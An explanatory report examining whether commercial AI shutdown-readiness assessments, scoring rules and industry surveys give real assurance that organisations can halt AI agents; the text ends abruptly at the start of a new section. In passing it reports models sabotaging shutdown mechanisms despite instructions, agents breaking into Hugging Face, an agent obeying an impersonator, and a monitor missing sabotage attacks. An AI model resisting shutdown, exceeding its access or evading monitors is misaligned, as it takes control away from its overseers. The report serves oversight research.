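# Whether commercial AI shutdown-readiness assessments and scored audits give meaningful assurance

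## What does it take to stop an AI system, and what does assurance mean?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and accounts so it can carry out multi-step tasks, such as reading an inbox, matching an invoice to an order and paying it. Companies have begun to give agents real work, and agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for. Consultancies, security firms, standards groups and non-profits now offer to judge whether an organisation could stop an AI system that misbehaves, and many of them give a score. Some sell readiness assessments, which turn answers to a set of questions, usually grouped by domain, into a score for how prepared the organisation is. Others carry out scored audits, in which an outsider grades the organisation, though how much evidence the outsider inspects varies a great deal.

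A board or regulator reading such a score wants to know about the organisation's shutdown capability, meaning its ability to halt an AI system, confirm that it has halted, and deal with whatever it has already started. The score may not match that capability. What an organisation can stop also depends on whether it is a developer, which builds an AI model and usually hosts it, or a deployer, which uses the model in its own products or work.

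### One bad payment

Suppose a company has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and sends payment instructions to the bank. At 14:00 the agent misreads a changed supplier record and starts paying the wrong account every three minutes. Detection comes at 14:40, when a clerk notices the same unfamiliar account number recurring in the ledger. She cannot switch the agent off, so she calls the finance manager, who calls the on-call engineer, who wants to rule out a reporting glitch. The decision to stop the agent comes at 15:10. Execution takes five minutes, ending at 15:15 when the engineer cuts off the agent's access to the banking system. Confirmation takes another twenty minutes, as he checks the logs and talks to the bank to make sure that no new instruction is arriving from anywhere. He declares the agent stopped at 15:35.

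The time to stop runs from the first harmful act to the confirmed halt, so it is a sum:

time to stop = detection + decision + execution + confirmation = 40 + 30 + 5 + 20 = 95 minutes

By 15:15 the agent had sent 25 wrong payments. The step most people picture when they hear "kill switch" took only five of the 95 minutes. Halving the time before anyone noticed the problem would have prevented six wrong payments, compared with at most one from halving that step.

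Detection is also the stage with no upper time limit, because a company won't stop a system if it never notices the fault. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses AI to monitor AI for sabotage. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the company tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks. Across ten trials, the monitor missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught eight every time, and caught the other twelve only some of the time. Specially designed attacks don't represent ordinary faults, so these figures don't give a detection rate for a malfunctioning payment agent. They do suggest that testing a monitor once shows little about how reliable it is.

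After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set a time limit on deciding whether to pause an agent's activity. For the most severe alerts, once an AI monitor has paged the responders, they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default is sensible because indecision leads to a pause. But the 30 minutes start with the page, so the rule doesn't limit how long the agents run before the monitor detects them, or how long the pause takes to carry out. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but this is the company's own estimate about a case whose outcome it already knew.

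A rule also doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, cites an aviation figure that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to go around. One answer is to take the decision away from people. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes "circuit breakers", preset limits that halt an agent without human intervention. A cap of three payments a day to any new account would have halted the agent in the example at 14:09, but it would also have delayed payment to a legitimate new supplier with four invoices due on the same day.

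### Where to cut, and what carries on

The engineer cut off the agent's credentials, the keys and logins it used to reach the bank. He could have chosen a different stop point, which is a place where someone can cut off activity, but every stop point leaves something running.

| Stop point | What the operator does | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | Kills the running program | Payments already with the bank, jobs in a scheduler, other agents that this one started |
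| Credentials | Revokes keys, tokens and logins | Payments already with the bank, sessions that stay valid until they expire |
| Network access | Blocks the agent's connections | Work on the local machine, instructions that left before the block |
| The model service | Cuts the link to the model, or withdraws the model | Scripts and schedules that need no model to run |
| The hardware | Powers down the machines or locks the chips | Copies on other machines, anything that left earlier |

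Residual activity is whatever continues after a stop, and in the payment case this is where money can be lost. Revoking a credential does not cancel a payment already sent. In a similar hypothetical in a Gulf News opinion piece, the business still has to find out whether each payment is pending, complete or open to recall. Halting further changes to customer records likewise leaves earlier incorrect changes in place. A company can sometimes restore its own database to an earlier state, but it cannot do the same to another party's bank records.

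All the stop points in the table lie outside the model, and Perez explains why they should. When a model "sends an email", it only produces a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends the message. That program is ordinary software, so ordinary measures will stop it whatever the model produces. Instructions to the model are a much weaker control. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Perez acknowledges that these set-ups were contrived. On a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios the comparable rate was about 16%, which is still too high for a control meant for emergencies.

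The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gives similar advice in *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*. It published this interim advice on 20 August 2026 and intends to replace it with formal guidance. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the advice that an organisation should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" on its agents. Killing the agent's process may not be enough, so the NCSC wants controls that rapidly restrict network access and break the connection between the agents and the infrastructure that runs the model. Some of its routine security advice also affects how well a stop works. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* lists giving each agent its own identity, using short-lived credentials, and counting every key and open session as part of the agent's "blast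 radius". If the payment agent had shared a login with the accounts department, revoking it would have locked the department out too. The NCSC asks for an immediate halt but doesn't give a time limit, so an assessor who wants to test against the advice has to set one.

Stops also differ in how much they shut down. Axios reports that the "Agent Kill Switch" sold by Salesforce's MuleSoft lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The company claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software firm ThoughtSpot argues that big organisations run thousands of connected models and agents, and that shutting them all down to stop one would do more damage than the incident. He wants the power to revoke one agent's access, plus a working map of how the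 systems depend on each other. Such a map would also help a company measure coverage, the share of running agents that a stop command reaches, which it cannot calculate without an inventory of its agents.

### What a deployer can stop, and what a developer can

The payment company, as the deployer, can shut down its own agent, revoke the credentials it issued and block its own network. If it rents the model from a developer, it can stop using the model but cannot shut it down. The developer can refuse service to one customer or withdraw the model from all of them, and the agent then has no model to run on. But the developer cannot access the customer's job scheduler and has no standing with the customer's bank. Perez adds the infrastructure operator, who runs the underlying machines, and concludes that each of the three can stop only part of an agentic system.

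Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, can run the model. If the developer publishes them, a deployer that runs the model on its own machines has more control than one that rents access, because it can switch off the model as well as the agent. The developer has less control, because it doesn't host that copy. Neither can recall the copies that other people have made. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) says that once weights are available to the public or to malicious actors, preventing their use becomes very hard. A developer's claim that it can shut down "the model" can therefore only cover the copies it hosts.

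Another way to stop an AI system is to disable the chips it runs on, but Axios notes that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is no single machine to unplug. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips be designed not to run without a valid authorisation. It says that versions of the technology exist but need hardening. Barnett and colleagues are less optimistic. They put control through hardware features in their lowest class of readiness, for measures that lack even working prototypes, though they see no technical obstacle to controls at the level of the data centre. A company with a payment agent cannot buy either kind of control this year.

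### Who may stop it, and on whose word

Perez's main complaint is that talk of switches, including the EU AI Act's "stop" button, hides most of the problem. He divides a stop into four dimensions. Technical affordances determine what someone can interrupt, where, how fast and with what collateral harm. Interruption authority determines who may use them, and over whose objection. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies a stop, and epistemic standing determines whose knowledge counts when people start, check or contest one.

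The payment company had the means to stop the system, but it lost half an hour because the clerk who had the evidence lacked the authority to act on it and the engineer with access hadn't seen it. If a supplier had phoned at 14:10 to ask where its money was, whether anyone treated the call as grounds for a stop would have depended on the supplier's standing, which software can't settle. A system can also obey someone who has no authority to stop it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

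Perez also applied the framework to some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, using two language models to code them independently. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional in informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical capacity in physical harms and agentic systems. Because language models did the coding and the database holds only harms that somebody noticed and reported, the 80% figure should not be read as a base rate for AI failures. The split still suggests that assessing agents by asking about policies and job titles can miss the element they most often lack, the technical capacity to stop them.

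### What it means to vouch for a stop

Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, given by someone who has examined evidence against stated criteria. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by Australia's cyber agency (ASD's ACSC) with five others from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, already tells organisations to establish "ongoing visibility and assurance" over their agents. The claim has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. "We can stop our payment agents" is too vague, but an assessor could test "We can stop every agent that holds banking credentials, at any hour, within fifteen minutes of an alert, and account for every payment it sent".

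In a self-assessment, a company answers questions about itself and nobody else checks the answers. A security manager may honestly but wrongly answer "yes" because she doesn't know that the finance team set up a second agent. In an advisory review, a consultant may examine a good deal, perhaps even a live test, but the client sets the scope and receives advice rather than a formal conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Certification is a certification body's decision that an organisation conforms to a published standard. The obvious standard here is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. It covers policies, responsibilities and reviews, so a company can conform to it and still be slow to stop an agent. In an audit opinion, an independent practitioner signs a conclusion, for people outside the company, on whether a particular claim holds against particular criteria.

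Any of these can be scored, and 72 out of 100 looks the same whether it came from a questionnaire or from six months of drills observed by an auditor. Buyers should also distinguish an assessor's credentials from the result of an assessment. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* covers a new accreditation from CREST, a non-profit body, for firms that test the security of AI systems. The accreditation attests only to the testing firm's competence and methods, not to the systems it tests.

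The international standard ISAE 3000 defines two levels of assurance that auditors can give. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states the conclusion positively, as in "in our opinion, the company can do this." Limited assurance involves less work and a higher risk of error, and the conclusion is worded negatively, as in "nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the company cannot." For the payment agent, limited assurance might rest on interviews and reading the shutdown procedure. It is hard to see how an auditor could give reasonable assurance without watching the agent being stopped.

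Assurance also depends on what the examiner looked at. Design effectiveness means that a control would work if people followed it, and operating effectiveness means that it did work over a period. American accountants use this distinction in SOC 2 reports, which they issue on service companies' security controls. A Type 1 report covers design at a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers operation over a period of months.

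The second sort of evidence is unusually hard to get for shutdown because companies seldom use the control. An auditor who wants to know whether managers approve new user accounts can sample forty approvals from the past year. But there may have been no emergency stops that year, which leaves nothing to sample unless the company has held drills in which staff carry out the stop and someone measures its effect. A check on a single date also becomes outdated quickly. A payment agent that passed in January may by June have a new model, two more bank connections and a second copy in the treasury department, none of which the January result covers.

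## What do the assessments on sale ask, and how is the score made?

As of October 2026, no established product seems to assess only shutdown readiness. BPS Cloud's *AI Kill Switch Playbook* comes closest in subject, but it gives no score. Its single page covers who may shut a system down, how fast, over what scope, and what must happen before anyone turns it back on. Kalyrex, a security consultancy, gives a score called the "Containment Maturity Index" after a three-to-four-week review, but the review covers cloud security in general and includes AI only "where applicable". The sample report for Nikhil Padala's *AI Agent Infrastructure Readiness Assessment*, a consultant's offer, covers the kill switch under a single subheading. Other vendors sell the switch itself, like the MuleSoft product that Axios described, but a board that buys one still doesn't know whether anyone would use it in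 time.

Stopping an AI system usually appears as a few items in a wider score for AI security or governance, if at all. Six instruments show the range. Peter Bassill's *AI security self-assessment* is a sheet of 25 questions from a security starter kit. CWS's *The AI Posture Check* is a free ten-minute web quiz from a firm that also sells audits. SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026) comes from an organisation best known for training security staff. Colleges send their software suppliers a long questionnaire called HECVAT, and EDUCAUSE's *How to Use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* explains how to mark it. CAGA's *Certified AI Governance Assessment* offers businesses a certificate to show their clients. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the industry body's scheme for AI services, which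 is built on its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls in 18 domains.

| Instrument | Who answers | Evidence behind a top answer | Items on stopping | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bassill | The company | Something it could show an outsider within five minutes | 1 of 25, and part of another | Other documents in the same kit |
| CWS | The company | None | 0 of 30 | A call with CWS, or its audit |
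| SANS Institute | The company | Documents or metrics, which nobody inspects | 0 of 15 | SANS advice and training |
| HECVAT, from EDUCAUSE | The supplier, then the college marks it | Written explanations, sometimes an auditor's report | 2, and 1 on restarting | The college's purchasing decision |
| CAGA | The company | None | 0 of 16 | A certificate and a registry entry |
| Cloud Security Alliance, Level 1 | The AI provider | Written answers, which software may grade | No separate result on the badge | A badge, then an independent assessment |

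HECVAT and the Alliance's scheme look at suppliers of AI products and services. The other four are for deployers.

### What counts as a good answer

In all six assessments, the organisation being assessed supplies the answers, at least at the entry level. The assessments differ in what the organisation must have to claim full marks.

Bassill has the strictest written rules on evidence, but nobody outside the company being scored checks that evidence. An item scores 0 for no, 1 for "partly / informally" and 2 for "yes, and I could show you", and a company whose evidence "is a feeling" should give itself a 1. Some items specify the evidence, such as a dated screenshot showing that a supplier's training on company data is switched off. Bassill suggests that a company scoring 43 or more, the top tier, score itself again with a sceptical colleague, because a score that high is "occasionally a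 scoring problem".

The SANS Institute uses a scale from 0 to 5 and tells companies to give themselves at most 2 for anything they can't back with a document, policy or metric. This rules out wishful answers, but it rewards documentation. A company can score above 2 with a well-written shutdown procedure that nobody has tried, while a company whose engineers often stop agents but keep no record of it is limited to 2.

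Neither CWS nor CAGA asks for proof. According to CWS's *How the AI Posture Check scores your security*, each question has four possible answers, worth 0 to 3 points, which amount to absent, aware, in progress and operational. CAGA's form has sixteen multiple-choice questions and an optional comment box, but no way to attach documents. The flattering answer is easy to spot, since "Yes — always reviewed by a human before use" is listed above "Rarely or Never". CAGA promises marks out of 100 in five categories on the form but advertises four categories on its website, and in neither place does it explain how it turns sixteen answers into those marks. The question about company size has no option for a business of 21 to 49 people. The form also doesn't name any published standard that a certified business has to meet.

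The volunteers who write HECVAT's questions decide in advance which answers count as compliant, but a college can overrule them, change a question's importance or leave a whole category out of the total. According to EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations*, the score isn't complete until the college has made these choices. Most colleges will also accept a recent SOC 2 Type 2 report, which is much better evidence than the supplier's own answer, provided the auditor tested the control that switches the AI off.

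At Level 1 of the Cloud Security Alliance scheme, a provider fills in a questionnaire about how it implements the controls. It can then submit the answers to Valid-AI-ted, software that grades them. The Alliance introduced this software for cloud services and now also uses it for the AI questionnaire, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. The Alliance claims that a pass gives assurance that the provider performed the self-assessment "with care". It may, but the software grades the provider's description of its controls, and a well-described control can still fail. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* reports that the detailed marks go privately to the provider. Members may submit as often as they like, and others may correct their answers and resubmit up to ten times. The badge therefore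 shows customers that the provider's answers passed, possibly after several attempts. An independent assessor is involved only at Level 2, usually to extend an existing security or AI management certificate.

### How much of the score is about stopping

Bassill's item E4 is the best question on stopping in the six assessments: "We can revoke an agent's access in under a minute, and have tested it". It specifies an action and a time limit, and requires a test. It is worth two of the 50 points. Another item gives credit when key suppliers have answered four questions in writing, including one about an off-switch.

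Even E4 covers only part of shutdown capability. The one-minute limit applies only to execution, the shortest stage in the payment example, and a company can earn both points with a single drill. The item doesn't cover payments already on their way to the bank. A company that scores zero on E4 and full marks elsewhere gets 48 out of 50, which Bassill labels "Exemplary". If it scores zero on all five questions about agents, including whether it knows that any of its AI can act, it still gets 40, earning the label "Governed" and the comment "Better than most firms of any size". The score sheet does have a column for each domain, so anyone who looks past the total can see the zero.

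A company can score all 90 points on the CWS quiz without any means of stopping an agent. The closest questions cover an incident response plan and a process to retire or replace models that become unsafe, which could take months. CWS advertises that every function of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the US government's voluntary guidance, falls within one of the quiz's six dimensions. But the framework has only four functions, all very broad. In the more detailed guidance under those functions, reproduced on the reference site myctrl.tools, NIST suggests regularly reviewing the procedures for bypassing an AI system and the incident thresholds for deactivating it. The quiz has no question on either, so "mapped to NIST" means only that its dimensions match the framework's broad functions.

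The question closest to shutdown in the SANS Institute tool asks whether, after an agent has caused harm, the company can trace the chain of authority from a human's approval to the agent's action, which helps only with investigating the harm afterwards. To reach level 4 on this question, a company must also track how long it takes to detect and resolve AI incidents, but a company that takes a week gets the same credit as one that takes ten minutes. Another question gives its top mark to companies that authorise AI agents to carry out first-line repairs on their own. No question asks whether a company could quickly take away the power it has given its agents.

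Other points in these tools help indirectly, by rewarding preparation for a stop. CWS, SANS and Bassill all credit an inventory of AI systems, which a company needs to measure coverage. SANS and Bassill also credit separate credentials for each agent. A company can complete all of these preparations without ever having tried to stop a system.

HECVAT addresses shutdown directly in item AIPL-03. *Emergency AI Feature Shutdown*, from HECVAT Pro, a commercial site that explains the questionnaire, describes the item as asking whether a supplier can quickly turn off its AI features when something goes wrong. It warns about products that would crash if their AI were disabled, and about switches that need several people's approval. A second item, covered in HECVAT Pro's *AI Feature Control and Opt-Out Options*, asks whether a customer can turn the features off for its whole account or for single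 users. This item may be worth more to a college, which could then act without waiting for the supplier. A third item covers turning the features back on, which many companies never test, according to HECVAT Pro.

These three items are part of a form with 321 questions, 32 of them about AI, according to SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0*. HECVAT Pro lists all three as "standard" importance, with a weight of 5 out of 10. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Higher Education* describes a "lite" review for low-risk products, in which the college reads only the questions marked as critical. A college doing a lite review would therefore skip the shutdown question unless it had raised that question's importance.

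Relying on a supplier's score leaves a deployer with a further gap. On independent assessments, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises customers to obtain the provider's audit report or certification and check it for gaps. The payment company could do this diligently and learn a good deal about the model's provider, but not how quickly its own engineer could revoke the agent's banking credentials.

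Paid audits can go further. In its *AI Agent QA & Audit*, Kaizen AI Lab offers to score every agent from 1 to 10 in five dimensions, and it lists kill-switch testing under two of them, security and governance. The cheapest tier costs $4,999 for up to 25 agents and relies on documents, interviews and exported settings. The next tier adds read-only access to configurations and logs. Read-only access is a sensible precaution, but Kaizen's staff can't use it to stop an agent, so a live test would need the client's staff to stop the agent while the assessor watches.

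### Adding, weighting, taking the minimum, setting a gate

A buyer needs the questions and the scoring rule to work out how much a missing stop mechanism lowers the score. Buyers can't always get both. Gartner's *AI Controls Assessment*, for example, uses what the firm calls a "proprietary three-pronged approach". Where the rule is public, the calculation is simple and the result can be alarming.

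A hypothetical assessment scores companies from 0 to 5 in six equally weighted domains, one of which is the ability to stop an AI system. Company A has no stop mechanism but is excellent at everything else, so it scores 0 in that domain and 5 in the other five. Company B has a working stop mechanism and is middling in every domain, so it scores 3 in each.

| Scoring rule | Company A | Company B |
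|---|---|---|
| Add the domains | 25/30 = 83% | 18/30 = 60% |
| Add, with double weight on stopping | 25/35 = 71% | 21/35 = 60% |
| Take the lowest domain | 0 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |
| Require at least 3 on stopping, then add | Fail | Pass, with 60% |

Simple addition puts the company that can't stop its agents 23 points ahead. Adding treats the domains as substitutes, as if good staff training could make up for the lack of an off-switch. In an emergency, a failure in one domain can make the whole response fail, even if the others are strong.

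Giving stopping more weight helps only if the weight is large. If stopping carries a share *w* of the total weight, company A scores 1 − *w*, while company B scores 60% whatever the weights. Company A falls behind only when *w* exceeds 40%. With six domains, stopping would need more than three and a third times the weight of each of the other five, and few people designing a general AI governance score would agree to that.

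Weights can also favour the wrong thing. myctrl.tools' *AAT-29.13—Agent Kill Switch / User Control* lists a weight of 4 for the agent kill switch control in the Secure Controls Framework, a large catalogue of security controls. myctrl.tools' *AAT-15.2—Responsibility To Supersede, Deactivate and/or Disengage AI & Autonomous Technologies* lists a weight of 10 for defining the criteria for deactivating an AI system and who is responsible for doing so. There is some reason to weight responsibility more heavily, since the payment company lost 30 minutes to confusion over who should decide and only five to the shutdown itself. But clear authority is useless without a switch, and a weighted sum can't show that one depends on the other.

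Kaizen AI Lab weights reliability at 30%, security at 25%, cost efficiency at 20%, governance at 15% and observability at 10%. Suppose an agent gets the lowest possible mark, 1, in both dimensions that include the kill switch, and 10 in the other three:

0.30 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.10 × 10 = 6.4

On Kaizen's scale 6.4 counts as "Governed", a stage whose description includes "documented kill switches".

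Taking the minimum prevents strength in one criterion from hiding failure in another. Under *Scoring & Implementation*, part of a maturity model from Defra, the UK's environment department, an organisation reaches a level in a dimension only if it meets every criterion at that level and all lower levels. But a minimum discards almost everything else. A third company with a perfect stop mechanism and a zero for staff training would get the same overall 0 as company A, though company A is clearly more worrying.

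The SANS Institute has a softer version, which caps a company's overall stage at one above its weakest pillar (a group of five questions). This catches a company that has neglected governance altogether, but it would miss a single absent control. If SANS replaced one of a pillar's five questions with one about stopping the AI, and a company scored 0 on it and 5 on the other four, the pillar would average 4 and the cap would still allow the top stage.

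With a gate, the assessor sets a condition that no total can buy back. Ivey Business School's *AI Governance Framework* shows how much depends on the drafting. It scores an AI project between 0 and 1 on reversibility (its "brakes"), stewardship and criticality, and combines them as

readiness = reversibility + stewardship + (1 − criticality)

A project needs a total of at least 2.0 for a Green rating, and at least 0.6 on both reversibility and stewardship. Consider a low-stakes project that is hard to reverse but has an excellent owner, scoring 0.2 on reversibility, 1.0 on stewardship and 0.1 on stakes. Its total is 0.2 + 1.0 + (1 − 0.1) = 2.1, which is enough for Green, but its reversibility score is too low. It avoids an automatic Red because Ivey applies that only when reversibility and stewardship are both at or below 0.4. A conscientious owner can therefore partly make up for poor reversibility.

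HECVAT lets college staff tick a "non-negotiable" box beside any question, which moves the question to a separate high-risk sheet. EDUCAUSE suggests using the box for deal-breakers. A college that cares about shutdown could tick it for AIPL-03, but it has to think of doing so and then turn the supplier down if the answer is no.

For shutdown, a gate is the best of the four rules, with an ordinary average for everything else, but the gate's condition needs careful wording. On the SANS scale, a 3 typically means that a process exists and is documented, so a company that has never stopped anything could pass a gate of "at least 3 on stopping". A better condition would be that, in a drill within the past six months, staff halted every agent holding banking credentials within fifteen minutes. Because a gate lets one answer decide the whole result, it also gives the company a strong reason to answer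 generously, so assessors should require evidence for that answer above all others.

### When the scorer sells the remedy

Most of these assessments direct users towards a purchase. The CWS quiz shows companies in the two lower tiers a button for a "Discovery Call" and those in the two upper tiers one for a "Standard Audit". The link passes the company's tier and gaps to the sales team. CWS is open about this, asks for no email address and keeps the answers in the user's browser unless the user clicks. It also says that it calibrated the tiers against real organisations, but it supports this only with a description of each tier and gives no data. SANS suggests a talk with an adviser who can "map a training path". DQS, a certification body, offers its own certification audits after its 22-point self-check on the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

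None of this shows that any firm has distorted a score, but the firms do have incentives to. One that sells repairs earns more when clients score badly, and one that sells certificates earns more when clients pass. Kaizen offers to implement the fixes its audit recommends, then sells monitoring at $149 to $349 a month, with a quarterly re-audit included. If a client buys the whole package, Kaizen audits its own repairs. Even so, the firm that finds a fault may well be the best one to fix it, and a small company may be glad to deal with one supplier.

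More awkwardly, CAGA issues certificates and also runs a registry where anyone can report a business for misusing AI or making false claims about it. After a review, CAGA may publish the report and name the company. It tells reported companies that they may respond or "pursue official CAGA verification".

Bassill's sheet has an open licence and refers readers to other parts of the same kit. EDUCAUSE lets suppliers use HECVAT for free, but a market has developed around it. HECVAT Pro provides a plain explanation of the shutdown question for free but reserves the "expert guidance" and "implementation roadmap" for higher access tiers.

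## How far can an organisation's own answers be trusted?

Several surveys in 2026, separate from the six assessments, asked security staff and technology managers about stopping AI, and many of the answers were unflattering.

In a European poll by ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, 59% of 681 respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident, and 21% said it could do so within half an hour. In ISACA's worldwide poll of more than 3,400 people, 56% did not know, 32% said within 60 minutes and 7% said longer. Only 12% of these respondents said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026).

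ISACA reads too much into the European result when it suggests that most organisations could leave a faulty system running for over half an hour. Respondents who don't know the answer haven't reported a slow stop, and an IT auditor may not know what the on-call engineer knows. Worldwide, 82% of the respondents who named a time (32 out of every 39) said an hour or less. But people whose organisation has a working stop mechanism are probably more likely to know how long it takes, so this figure may overstate how many organisations can stop a system quickly.

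Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling sensitive data, surveyed 459 security, compliance and technology professionals in the second quarter of 2026. Its *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* (2026) reports that 21% of organisations had deployed a kill switch, and that 23% of organisations running AI in production had never tested their termination process from end to end. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) gives the share with a kill switch "formally deployed" as 30%, which doesn't quite match. Perhaps 30% have a switch and 21% have tested it, although Kiteworks also gives 21% as the share that have deployed one.

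Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) reports the bleakest figure, with only 6% of respondents saying they could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. Gravitee, which sells a platform for managing agents, surveyed 900 senior technology leaders in October 2026, 600 in the United States and 300 in Britain. Of these, 58% had already had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident, so many were answering from experience.

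### Why the figures don't line up

Companies gave much better answers in two other surveys about much the same ability. In *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) from Okta, which sells identity-management software, 26% of companies said they could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 32% said they could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes. The Cequence survey sampled 202 leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, according to Lagonsin's *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (2026).

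| Survey | Who answered | What they said their organisation could do or had | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA, Europe | 681 audit, security and related professionals | Halt an AI system within 30 minutes | 21% |
| ISACA, worldwide | Over 3,400 people in the same kinds of job | Halt an AI system within 60 minutes | 32% |
| Kiteworks | 459 security, compliance and technology professionals | A deployed kill switch, with no time limit | 21% |
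| Gravitee | 900 senior technology leaders | Revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour | 6% |
| Okta | Security leaders | Revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes | 26% |
| Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders at large organisations | Detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, automatically | 32% |

Okta's and Gravitee's surveys must differ in whom they reached or in what respondents took the question to mean. Otherwise, more than four times as many companies could do the job in minutes as could do it within an hour, which is impossible. Cequence's test should be the hardest in the table because it includes detection, yet its share ties for the highest. The two ISACA figures have different cut-offs, so they don't show that Europeans are slower. None of the six figures should serve as an industry average.

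All of these sponsors have something to sell to a worried reader, including ISACA, which offers credentials in AI audit, security and risk. Kiteworks and Gravitee took the useful precaution of hiring outside firms to collect the answers, but a sponsor can still influence a survey through its questions. Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two-thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human* (2026) discloses that Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey of 228 professionals and helped write the questionnaire.

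Claims about trends need the same caution. Kiteworks had forecast that 60% of organisations would lack a tested kill switch. It then measured 79%, and on that basis says the gap has widened. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* repeats the comparison. The 60% matches an earlier survey of 225 leaders, described in Kiteworks' *New Research Reveals Most Organizations Can't Prove Where Their Data Lives*, in which 60% lacked "kill-switch capabilities", with no mention of testing. A different sample and a stricter definition could raise the share by 19 points without any company getting worse.

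Kiteworks also turned its survey answers into a readiness index, on which the average organisation scored 16.2 out of 100. The index multiplies a score for data security by a score for AI governance:

index = (security score × AI governance score) / 100

The index multiplies the scores on its two parts, so an organisation with 50 on both gets 25, and one with 70 on both gets 49. Like taking the minimum, this makes it harder for a strong part to offset a weak one. But the average scores on the two parts were 39 and 35, which are poor but not close to zero. A reader who takes 16.2 for an ordinary percentage will think that companies have about a sixth of the controls, when on average they reported more than a third. The index also covers far more than stopping, drawing on 11 security controls and 19 AI governance capabilities.

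Kiteworks' scores rely on respondents' answers, and nobody inspected the controls they reported. Its press release claims that the scores can't be "inflated by perception", because they count deployed controls and not how confident people feel. Asking whether a control exists is better than asking how ready someone feels, but Kiteworks itself doubts some of the answers. It suggests that the 35% who reported finding no unapproved AI tools probably can't detect them.

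### When somebody checks

The scores that American defence contractors give themselves can be far from the truth. The Defense Department has them report a score for how fully they have implemented NIST SP 800-171, a published list of security controls. Scores run from −203 to 110, and can be negative because a missing control can lower the score by several points.

In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. The company did not correct the official record until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. MORSECORP admitted these facts when it settled the case for $4.6 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

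On this 313-point scale, the company had placed itself 98% of the way up, while the consultant placed it 19% of the way up. Its security could have worsened in the eighteen months between the two scores, but MORSECORP also admitted that it had not fully implemented the controls at any time from January 2018 to February 2023. It didn't have a consolidated written security plan for each of the systems covered until January 2021, the month it reported 104.

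Vague questions can't explain an error of that size, since the controls were public and detailed. The company also had a strong reason to score well. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* reports that the case began with a lawsuit by the company's own head of security. He alleged that senior executives knew of a "chronic failure" to comply and that contracts worth tens of millions of dollars depended on the company's claims, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ's Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*. Both points are allegations, unlike the company's eleven months of inaction after the consultant's warning. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls the settlement the first under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government, to rest on a contractor's failure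 to update its self-score after a third party gave it a lower one.

We can't tell from one case how many contractors overstate their scores. This one came to light because an insider sued, and he received $851,000 of the settlement. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts nine settlements since the government began pursuing such cases in 2021, three of them about knowing failure to comply with NIST's controls. The number of settlements may have little to do with how often scores are wrong. Still, MORSECORP was answering precise questions under threat of legal penalties, and its score was off by 246 points. A company filling in a free AI quiz answers vaguer questions and usually faces no penalty for wrong answers, though it may also have no contract to win by overstating its score.

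### Four ways to get the answer wrong

In MORSECORP's case the problem was incentive, but people can also give wrong answers because they don't know the right one, the question is ambiguous, or they overrate their own work. These causes are worth separating because a remedy for one may not fix another.

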